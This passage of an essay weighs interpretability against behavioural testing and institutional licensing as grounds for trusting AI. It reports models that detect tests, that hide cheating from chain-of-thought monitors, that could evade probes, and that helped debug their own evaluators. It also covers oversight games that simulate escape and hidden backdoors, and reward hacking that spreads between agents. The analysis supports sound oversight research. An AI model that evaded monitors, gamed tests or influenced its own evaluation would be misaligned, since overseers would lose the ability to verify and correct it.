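Behavioural tests and white-box checks may fail for different reasons. A behavioural test fails when a bad model behaves well, for instance because it has recognised the test, while a white-box check fails when researchers misread a feature or their tools miss it. Nanda told Wiblin that if he were locked in a room and planning an escape, he would find it much harder to evade a good brain scan than a guard reading his notebook. Researchers can read activations from early in the computation, before the model could work out that someone may be watching. A model also has little room for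 elaborate planning before it writes anything down. Nanda estimates that a model with 100 layers can do only 5 or 10 useful steps of reasoning for each word.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes using tests to elicit behaviour and interpretability to investigate its causes. The two methods complement each other, but both can miss a behaviour that no test elicits if researchers study activations only on the test inputs. In the invented payment model, for example, the activations on the 200 test payments would not reveal the exception for the thief's account.

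Probes can share the blind spots of tests in another way, because researchers train them on examples somebody has already recognised as bad. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model reasoning that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. A test built from the same examples would also miss it.

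Researchers need known bad cases to measure the overlap, and for deception they mostly have to create them. They can train a hidden goal into a model and see which checks find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises one such exercise but points out that the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. The overlap measured on planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to the overlap on faults that arise in other ways.

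### Whether stand-in tasks crowd out understanding

Critics of the DeepMind team accept that partial explanations are useful but object to how it measures progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, the critical essay of May 2026, describes two scoreboards. One records whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and the other records whether a method improved a chosen result, such as the rate of deception. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. The essay predicts that the second scoreboard will displace the first, because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress and internal methods have to compete with black-box methods that need fewer resources.

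*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds the logical objection that success on a stand-in task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail on the goal. In the Sonnet result, for example, misbehaviour could have risen because the model no longer believed it was in a test, or because the change itself encouraged misbehaviour. The 8 per cent figure is consistent with both explanations, so researchers need some understanding of the mechanism to interpret such results.

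The team's best reply is that a stand-in task can itself measure understanding. Examples include recovering a hidden goal and predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. The team also says that comparison with simple baselines is crucial when a project offers a new method and less important when it offers an insight. This answers part of the criticism, but the team believes that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are in practice methods, so most projects would still face the comparison that worries the critic.

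Others object to choosing a goal in advance. One commenter on the team's statement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The computer scientist David Bau (2025) also defended open-ended research in *In Defense of Curiosity*, drawing a parallel with the history of Venetian glassmaking. The team grants that the most important insights may come from undirected work and wants some of the field to continue with it. But it expects that too many researchers will choose such work because they enjoy it, and it advises them to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they have found. The Anthropic group behind the Sonnet result does not follow that timetable, and in one project it explored for a month or two without a clear objective before it found a direction that represents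 the model's assistant persona.

These positions have a good deal in common. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible, but say they do not mean to downplay exploratory research. Barez and colleagues count the pragmatic approach as one of six orientations in the field and do not think any of them is best for every purpose.

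### When developers optimise against the signal

Supporters of full explanation also object that a signal of bad behaviour loses its value once developers select or train models against it, a point made by a commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The white-box check then fails on the cases that matter.

Nanda agrees that this can happen. He told Wiblin that if developers train a model not to trigger a deception probe, the model may stop deceiving people or may represent deception in a form that is harder to study. He cites an OpenAI experiment on models that pretended to pass programming tests by hard-coding the answers. When researchers trained the models' chain of thought to show no sign of cheating, the models still cheated a good deal but no longer mentioned it. He recommends keeping the probe's output out of training. Internal checks are hard to evade largely because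 a model gets little feedback on whether it has evaded them, and training against a probe supplies that feedback.

A developer could use the signal less directly, by rejecting any model that the check flags and training another. The commenter agrees that this should produce evasion more slowly, but it still weakens the check. If every attempt yields a bad model and the check has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passes within seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. The developer would then release a bad model that had passed the check, even though nobody had trained it to evade the check.

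Goodfire thinks developers can use interpretability during training if they avoid working against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. It proposes shaping what the model learns from each example, instead of penalising unwanted behaviour that training still encourages. Researchers supervised by Nanda's team tried something similar on a small scale. They ablated the directions for an unwanted concept while fine-tuning a model, so that the model would not learn to rely on it. A developer who did this would still want a separate check that was not used in training.

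## The case for relying on tests instead of explanations

Researchers who want a full explanation of a model and those who would settle for a partial one agree that knowing how it works helps people decide whether to trust it. Others think trust does not require this knowledge. People rely on many things they do not understand, which is often reasonable if those things have passed good tests. The most familiar examples come from medicine.

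### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. The requirement is based on the assumption that experts can justify their decisions from knowledge of causes, as a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will bear its load. London thinks engineers can do this because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors rarely know the causes that well, so their best evidence that a treatment works comes from trials.

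Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. London would therefore treat a diagnostic model much like a drug. Regulators would approve it only for specific tasks on which it had proved accurate. Its developers would look for the conditions in which its accuracy drops, compare it with current practice in a trial on new patients, and keep auditing it afterwards.

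London's most difficult example is a neural network that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than the general population because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Critics took this as a reason to prefer a less accurate model that doctors could read and correct. London replies that the prediction was right for patients who receive standard care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care most.

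A test on past hospital records would have confirmed the pneumonia model's prediction that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Someone had to notice what the model had learned to see the danger. A trial on new patients might also have revealed it, but only by letting the model influence who received intensive care. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The pneumonia model fits this distinction because a doctor who knew why asthmatic patients survived could overrule it.

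A more serious weakness of the comparison with drugs is that some language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as outside it, so a trial shows what will happen to similar patients elsewhere. This objection applies mainly to general-purpose language models. It has little force against the diagnostic systems London had in mind, because a model that only reads X-rays receives the same kind of image in a trial as in a clinic.

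### Reliability as justification

Philosophers have developed a more general version of the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, they generally agreed in the 1960s that knowledge requires a belief that is true and justified. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands that process. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain is justified in believing that it is raining, even if they know nothing about the retina.

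*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning and contrasts it with the view that justification requires transparency. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reason to accept that account. On Durán's view, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Besides having a good record, the algorithm must be disposed to give true outputs in appropriate cases that have not yet arisen.

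In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) writes that the evidence for an algorithm's reliability includes its technical performance, the soundness of the scientific concepts it uses, and its acceptance by the relevant community after debate, replication and, in medicine, clinical trials. People trust microscopes for similar reasons. Microscope makers follow the laws of optics, trained people use the instruments, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

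Durán does not think that accuracy in tests is enough to justify believing a network's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal, and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. To check that the network had not merely memorised its examples, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Durán denies that the original network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because the network used no concept of criminality beyond the two labels and its result had no connection to a body of scientific knowledge.

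Most people would agree with this verdict, but it is awkward for the theory. The classifier would pass if accuracy were the only standard. Durán rejects it because nobody has a good reason to expect facial features to reveal criminality. This comes close to asking for an explanation, although of crime rather than of the network's internals. The same demand is hard to meet for a language model, because developers do not program a theory of honesty into it. Whatever concept of honesty it has comes from training.

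A track record is most convincing when people can check the answers independently. Beisbart's Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) begins with AlphaFold 2, a model that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate, and Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing the next one. He still treats the general question of when people may base beliefs on AI as unsettled, and notes that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field. Biologists can check a predicted structure by experiment, but developers have no comparable way to check whether a model's reassuring answer was honest.

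### Rare errors and the range of cases

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that an algorithm can be right almost every time and still not deserve trust, because a single error may be bad enough to discredit it. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included parts that had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity was too large to store as a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. One failure among so many successful runs is statistically insignificant, but nobody would still call the software reliable.

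Durán replies to the objection by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If an error does not recur when people run the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and the algorithm may still be reliable. If the error recurs, the evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or incomplete. For example, a face-recognition system that fails on people in surgical masks was reliable only for uncovered faces, and its users should trust it only for those.

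This reply defends the theory but does less to protect the people who use the algorithm. In the invented payment model, releasing large payments to the thief's account is a systematic error. The bank could reproduce it repeatedly, but only after learning which account to try. Durán could then point out that the bank's evidence had been incomplete, but the bank might already have lost the money.

The payment model also shows that reliability depends on the range of cases over which it is measured. Suppose the model processes 1,000 large payments, one of them to the thief's account. It handles 99.9 per cent of the large payments correctly, but none of those to the thief's account. The payment to the thief belongs to both ranges, so a reliabilist needs a principled way to decide which figure counts. A related difficulty, known as the generality problem, is how to specify the process whose reliability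 matters.

Restricting tests to realistic cases helps, but it may not be enough. Researchers found that an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97 per cent of possible poses wrong. It classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. A car on a motorway will rarely encounter an overturned bus, so the classifier may still be reliable there. But the cases a system encounters can change after testing. Models that forecast demand became inaccurate when the pandemic changed what people bought. An adversary can also choose which cases the system encounters.

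### Whether running a model is enough

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the boldest claim for tests, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas the ability to run a model at will is both. Shen takes the idea of a contract from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* and states it mathematically. A contract specifies the data that the model will receive, the tasks that measure its behaviour on those data, and a rule *S* that returns 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The degree of trust that a person should have in the model is then a probability:

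P(*S* = 1 | *B*)

Here *B* is the person's evidence about how the model behaves. Shen calls each item a behaviour certificate, meaning a piece of evidence and the conclusion it supports. A certificate might be a test score or a proof that the order of the inputs cannot affect the output.

Shen starts from the premise that an AI system is a tool and not a moral agent, so trusting it only means predicting its behaviour. Anyone who can run the model at will can try it on any data and any task, and can therefore collect evidence about any contract. Shen concludes that running the model is sufficient for evaluating trust, and that looking inside it is therefore unnecessary.

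Shen argues that looking inside a model is not enough to verify it. Programmers still test complex programs they have read, and scientists do not accept a drug on theoretical arguments alone. People must therefore also run the model, though Shen grants that knowledge of the internals can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple.

Running the model is not necessarily sufficient, because testers can be free to try any input and still not know what the model does on the inputs that matter, such as a payment to the thief's account. Shen concedes that building trust through testing may take enormous effort.

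Shen also applies different standards to the two methods. Shen considers running the model sufficient because it lets a person collect evidence and arrive at some probability, but acknowledges that a person who can only inspect the model can do this too. Shen then calls inspection insufficient because it may not support an accurate judgement of a complex model. By that stricter standard, running the model may also be insufficient. Shen cites Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that reading a program may not be enough to establish that it is trustworthy. But Thompson's example was a hidden backdoor that opened to a particular password, which ordinary tests would probably miss too.

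If testers can obtain plenty of the cases that the contract covers, they can estimate the model's performance directly, as Shen recommends. Otherwise they must test it on substitute data and infer how it will behave on the real cases. Some early medical models performed well at the hospital that supplied their data, and researchers wrongly concluded that they would also work at other hospitals.

This inference is especially difficult for models that recognise tests. Shen treats AI systems as deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output once any random numbers are fixed. A deterministic model can still behave well only during tests, because a tester's prompt and a real user's prompt are different inputs. Being able to run the model at will then helps only if testers can write prompts that the model cannot distinguish from real ones.

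Shen does think interpretability is useful, mainly for finding faults. Researchers discovered that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could predict that it would do badly on pictures of sauce without a spoon, without collecting any. Shen is much more doubtful about using explanations to establish that a model will perform well, and agrees with Rudin that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places. Experiments have found that people can trust a transparent model too much, even when it performs worse than an opaque one, and that they are less able to correct its mistakes.

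Barez and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They would use mechanistic methods to verify that a capability is absent. The disagreement depends partly on how complete the explanation is.

### Complex systems and whole representations

The May 2025 AI Frontiers article mentioned earlier opposes mechanistic interpretability for a different reason, arguing that mechanistic explanations of large models are probably out of reach. Complex systems are easier to understand through their large-scale patterns, which is why meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule. If a paragraph could describe everything a model does, a far simpler model could presumably do the same work. A short description must also omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

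The article supports this argument with a list of methods that disappointed researchers. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision, but a 2020 paper found that some barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2021 researchers thought they had found what activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, until a different dataset produced a different pattern. DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and identified components that seemed to perform a particular task, but they did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The article concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

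Later work has weakened that verdict somewhat. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit they studied to predict two failures before observing them, although in a very small model. The argument about unusual cases also applies to tests, which can miss the same rare inputs that an explanation omits.

The article proposes representation engineering as an alternative, in which researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them without tracing the circuits that produce them. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which the article treats as evidence that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. It reports that representation engineering has made models more honest and more resistant to attack.

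Representation engineering is a white-box method, so it does not rely on tests alone. It is similar to how Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations. But a researcher who strengthens a pattern associated with honesty still has to find out whether the model has become more honest. If they can only do this by testing its behaviour, the conclusion is no more trustworthy than the test.

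### Validation as a legal requirement

*Beyond Explainability* proposes making validation a central requirement of AI regulation. It classifies systems by whether they are valid and whether people can explain them. A valid but opaque system, such as a well-tested diagnostic tool, may be suitable for important decisions. A system that people can explain but have not fully validated is suitable only for development and exploration, perhaps in a regulatory sandbox, where developers try out a product under supervision with lighter rules. A system that is neither valid nor explainable needs strict controls, and in some cases a ban.

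The EU's AI Act and the US Federal Reserve's guidance on financial models already require testing and validation, and China requires validation reports for high-risk systems. President Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in 2025, but the US Office of Management and Budget continued to stress validation that year. *Beyond Explainability* proposes adding checks after deployment, independent auditors and publicly funded test data that smaller companies could use. It also suggests strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm a system causes even if the developer was not negligent.

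A model's reliability depends on the range of cases, so one that has passed at one hospital may fail at the next. A regulator's approval therefore has to specify where and for what purpose people may use the model, as London proposed for medicine, rather than simply certify that it is valid. *Beyond Explainability* acknowledges that researchers still need to establish how far a system that changes over time can be validated.

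Validation also does little for people the system has wronged. Someone wrongly refused a loan may not be able to tell whether the data or the algorithm was at fault, even if the system is right about most applicants. *Beyond Explainability* would therefore still require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that when the use of a model needs moral justification, robust human processes are necessary as well as reliability.

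Most people who rely on a validated model will never run the tests themselves. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) revise computational reliabilism for these users. A model may be reliable even if a particular user has no good reason to think so, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that responsible users need reasons of their own. They expect this will usually require institutions that divide the checking among different people.

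## The case for delegated trust

Anyone who relies on a model because an institution approved it believes something about the model without having the evidence for it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often most rational to trust others in this way instead of checking, and that much of what people count as knowledge rests on such trust.

### Believing on someone else's evidence

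Hardwig starts with things he believes without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He then describes a person, A, who has investigated a claim and has evidence that it is true, and another, B, who has no such evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig concludes that B also has good reasons to believe it, though of an odd kind. B's reasons show that A knows the subject, but they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself, even if a thousand more people come to believe it on A's word.

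B may be unable to repeat A's investigation or even to follow it. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and still thinks he is justified in believing the theory of relativity. He could try to learn enough to check each expert himself, but people who did this for everything would end up with cruder, less tested beliefs. B can also ask someone else about A, as patients do when they ask their doctor to recommend a cardiologist. This lengthens the chain of trust, but somebody at the end of it must still have the evidence.

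Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how often a beam of light produced a rare kind of particle. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 combined working years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig leaves his readers to decide whether a person can know something without having the evidence for it or whether only the group knows it. A later paper, *Group agency and epistemic dependency*, argues that people can attribute a belief to a group without denying that its members hold it too.

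In a long chain of trust, it is easy to overlook that someone must have the evidence. In the invented payment model, the bank might trust a regulator, who trusts an auditor, who trusts an engineer. If the engineer examined only part A, nobody in the chain knows about the exception for the thief's account, even if they all signed the approval.

### When deference is reasonable

Hardwig thinks a lay person may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a lay person should suspend judgment if possible. This advice is uncomfortable for anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system, because specialists disagree about how much the available checks establish.

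Competence and honest incentives are therefore necessary, but a person who cannot judge either directly needs further protection. Accountability gives the expert a reason to be careful, and the power to withdraw trust limits the damage if the expert is wrong. Alexandru Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, treats this power as part of delegation itself. A manager who delegates a task keeps the authority to change or cancel the arrangement, and Mateescu argues that people who let AI systems act for them should keep it too.

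*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses a distinction by the security specialist Bruce Schneier to explain why institutions matter here. People trust a friend to post a letter because they know the friend's character. They trust the postal service to deliver it because rules and laws constrain the service. Chatbots come across as something like a person, so users tend to trust them as they would a friend. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is a mistake, and that people should trust an AI system only in the way they trust the postal service.

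### Licensing a use without explaining the model

*The Open Box Fallacy*, published in May 2026, proposes what such rules might look like for AI. It separates the question of how a system works, which mechanistic evidence can partly answer, from the question of whether an institution should authorise a particular use of it. The paper accepts that evidence about a model's internals is relevant to authorisation, but the fallacy in its title is to demand that such evidence decide the matter. A model that nobody can explain may be acceptable for a narrow task whose outputs people can check. Understanding a model perfectly may not be enough to justify using it if no one monitors it or answers for its mistakes.

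The paper recommends that institutions authorise specific uses of a model rather than the model in general, as London proposed for medical AI. This is because a model can perform well on some tasks and poorly on others. In a field experiment with consultants, AI improved the speed and quality of work on many tasks, but on one complex management task, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. The same model might therefore be suitable for drafting letters but not for making diagnoses on its own.

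The main comparison is with surgeons. Hospitals and regulators require training, examinations and supervised practice, but nobody asks for a theory of a surgeon's thought processes before letting her operate. They monitor her results, patients can sue her, and a professional body can take away her licence. Hospitals and regulators authorise her performance in a limited role under these constraints.

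This comparison supports limited authorisation better than it supports confidence in the result. Examiners can test a surgeon on a sample of cases because they have long experience of how human skill carries over to other cases. If AI is as uneven as the paper argues, a good result on one task is weaker evidence about a similar task than it would be for a surgeon. Models may also detect that they are being tested. In a study the paper cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. In response, the paper proposes involving several kinds of evaluator, including technical specialists and people affected by the system, and publishing their disagreements instead of averaging them.

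#### Six properties and the weakest one

The paper requires six properties of any high-stakes use:

- **A defined domain**, because ability varies between similar tasks.
- **Independent checks**, because developers' own reports may be incomplete or self-serving.
- **Monitoring**, because performance can change after release.
- **Accountability**, which means a named person or organisation responsible for harm.
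- **A way to appeal**, because the people affected notice errors that evaluators miss.
- **A way to withdraw the system**, with triggers that the institution sets in advance.

An assessor gives each property a score *v* of 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The paper calls the resulting profile Verification Coverage. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆)

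Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to decide which patients to see first, and it has five of the six properties on the list but no procedure for withdrawing the model. An equal-weight average gives 5/6, or about 0.83, which makes the hospital look nearly ready. The minimum is 0, so the hospital may not use the model. The rule is this strict because strength in one property cannot make up for the absence of another. With excellent monitoring, the hospital would learn that the model had started to fail, but nobody would have the authority or a plan to stop using it. A score of 1 only allows an institution to consider the model and does not oblige anyone to approve it.

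The paper then rates existing rules for automated decisions in five fields, mostly in the United States. "High" means law, regulation or routine practice provides the property, "medium" means it is partial, voluntary or unevenly enforced, and "low" means it is minimal or hard to use in practice.

| Field | Domain | Checks | Monitoring | Accountability | Appeal | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
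| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Hiring | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Vehicles and critical infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, offered as a diagnosis and not as a measurement. Credit rates well on appeal because American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan. Vehicle manufacturers must report certain crashes, but a pedestrian has little opportunity to challenge the use of a self-driving system. In criminal justice, a judge is clearly responsible for the decision, yet courts have used proprietary risk scores such as COMPAS with little outside checking. Some ratings are debatable. Hiring gets "medium" for appeal, although the paper argues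 that New York City's law on hiring tools gives a rejected applicant no meaningful way to appeal. The hiring row also covers state laws, which may explain the difference.

Every field has at least one "low" rating. The paper does not give a method for converting these ratings to ones and zeros, but if "low" counts as 0, all five fields fail, including medicine, the paper's best example of trust without explanation. A defender could reply that the rule shows what each field should repair next, but the result still weakens the appeal to history, because institutions have evidently authorised much expertise and technology without meeting this standard.

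#### Hidden aims

One objection is that a deceptive model could pass the tests, satisfy the reviewers and cause no incidents until it had an opportunity to do harm. *The Open Box Fallacy* accepts that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim, but replies that detection does not provide control. In one medical study, researchers could read information about hazards from a model's internals far more reliably than the model acted on it, a gap of 53 percentage points.

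That reply is incomplete. A regulator who detects a deceptive aim can refuse the licence without having to correct the aim. The paper concedes that mechanistic evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. If deception is such a case and nobody can yet supply the evidence, Hardwig's chain of trust does not lead to anyone who has it.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Regulators in many industries ask for documented risk management, traceable tests and incident reports because absolute verification is not achievable. According to the paper, this is adequate for claims that people can break down into checkable parts, but not for the claim that a danger is absent.

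#### Who does the checking

An institution's approval is also only as reliable as its auditors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in American government agencies, warns that auditors who work inside an agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. It proposes keeping these auditors for their expertise but adding government auditors from outside the agency and a central review of the most important systems.

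Outside review of AI developers already happens on a small scale. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it disputed several of the supporting claims and suspected that similar behaviours might remain undetected. Such a review is more informative than a simple approval because readers learn which parts of the argument an outsider found weak. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, assessed how verifiable Anthropic's documentation was and did not evaluate the models directly.

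### AI systems that inspect other AI systems

People cannot read everything a widely used model writes, and human audits are slow. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives these as reasons for building AI agents to audit models. In testing, the agents uncovered hidden goals, built evaluations and identified worrying behaviour. Anthropic also released Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation, talks to the model under test, adapts to its replies and picks out the most interesting transcripts.

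Delegating audits to AI models is appealing because the audits involve so much work. According to a summary of Anthropic's method, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the company runs 2,300 sessions for each model it tests, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model conducts the sessions, and a separate judge model scores the results on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. At one hour per session, a person working a 40-hour week would need more than a year to conduct them. Anthropic has also reported unfavourable results for its newest model, with Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than an earlier model.

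But the auditor is a learned model too, and someone has to establish that it is reliable. If another model does this, that model needs checking as well. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) frames this problem as "who audits the auditor?" Practitioners in the research behind *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know whether the auditing agents used current attack methods, whether their suggestions had become repetitive, and how reliably they detected failures. The paper recommends evaluating the agents periodically, alongside the system they audit.

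The problem is most serious when the model helps to check itself. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Claude Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes the company's acknowledgment that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence how its own abilities are measured. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observed that most of the results in that model's system card came from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. A June 2026 system card from Anthropic includes a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment.

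Using a different model as the judge helps less if it is closely related to the model being judged. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the model's evaluators were mostly from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Errors shared by the judge and the judged model limit this check, just as overlapping errors limit Nanda's portfolio of checks.

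Bloomfield and Rushby compare using AI feedback to train AI to a fox guarding a henhouse, although they admit that it seems rather effective. To stop the regress in systems that must fail very rarely, they would surround each AI component with simpler guards, and those guards with simpler ones still, until the last is conventional software that engineers fully understand. A bank could guard the payment model with one ordinary rule that holds every payment over 10,000 euros. The method works only if simple software can check the requirement. They conclude that it cannot give strong assurance for general-purpose models, because a guard that enforced broad principles such as fairness would need its own accurate model of the world.

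### Overseers weaker than the systems they oversee

A conventional guard can be much simpler than the system it guards, but an auditor looking for deception may need ability comparable to that of the system it audits. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent grows. They had language models play four games in which the overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop the opponent, called the Houdini. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides and picks the correct one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor.

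The researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*ɢ and the Houdini's is *E*ʜ, the chance that the Guard wins is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ʜ − *E*ɢ)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The results varied by game. In Debate, on one set of questions, greater ability helped judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the overseer, but only because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. The working faults were no harder to spot when a stronger model had written them.

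Developers might bridge a large capability gap in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees one stronger still. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Splitting oversight into more steps makes each contest easier for the Guard, but each step adds another contest that the overseer can lose. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating, and the target is 500 points more capable than the first Guard. With one step, the Houdini is 500 − 200 = 300 points ahead, and the Guard wins about 15 per cent of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each Guard is 50 points behind and wins about 43 per cent of the time, so the chance that both win is about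 18 per cent. With three steps, each Guard is a slight favourite at 55 per cent, but the chance that all three win falls to 16 per cent.

Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight using the best number of steps would succeed 9.4 per cent of the time in Wargames, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code, 13.5 per cent in Mafia and 51.7 per cent in Debate. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. For comparison, they cite an American target of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor.

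These percentages are not forecasts for real oversight. The researchers measured only single contests and calculated the results for several steps by assuming that the steps were independent. They told the models to act deceptively instead of studying models that had learned to do so, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. The models are now well out of date. A more durable finding is that the outcome depends on whether the overseer or the model being overseen gains more from greater ability, so developers could look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer. Even good oversight fails if developers repeat it often enough. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure, the chance of having avoided failure falls to half after about 69 rounds.

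### Cheating that spreads between agents

Engels and colleagues studied overseers and opponents in isolated games, but in practice AI agents often work in groups and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) investigated whether cheating spreads in such groups. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate working session of a model. The experiments used five OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, but most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

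Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent that cheated wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their submissions, with an automatic label showing whether each had been accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one statement in their instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

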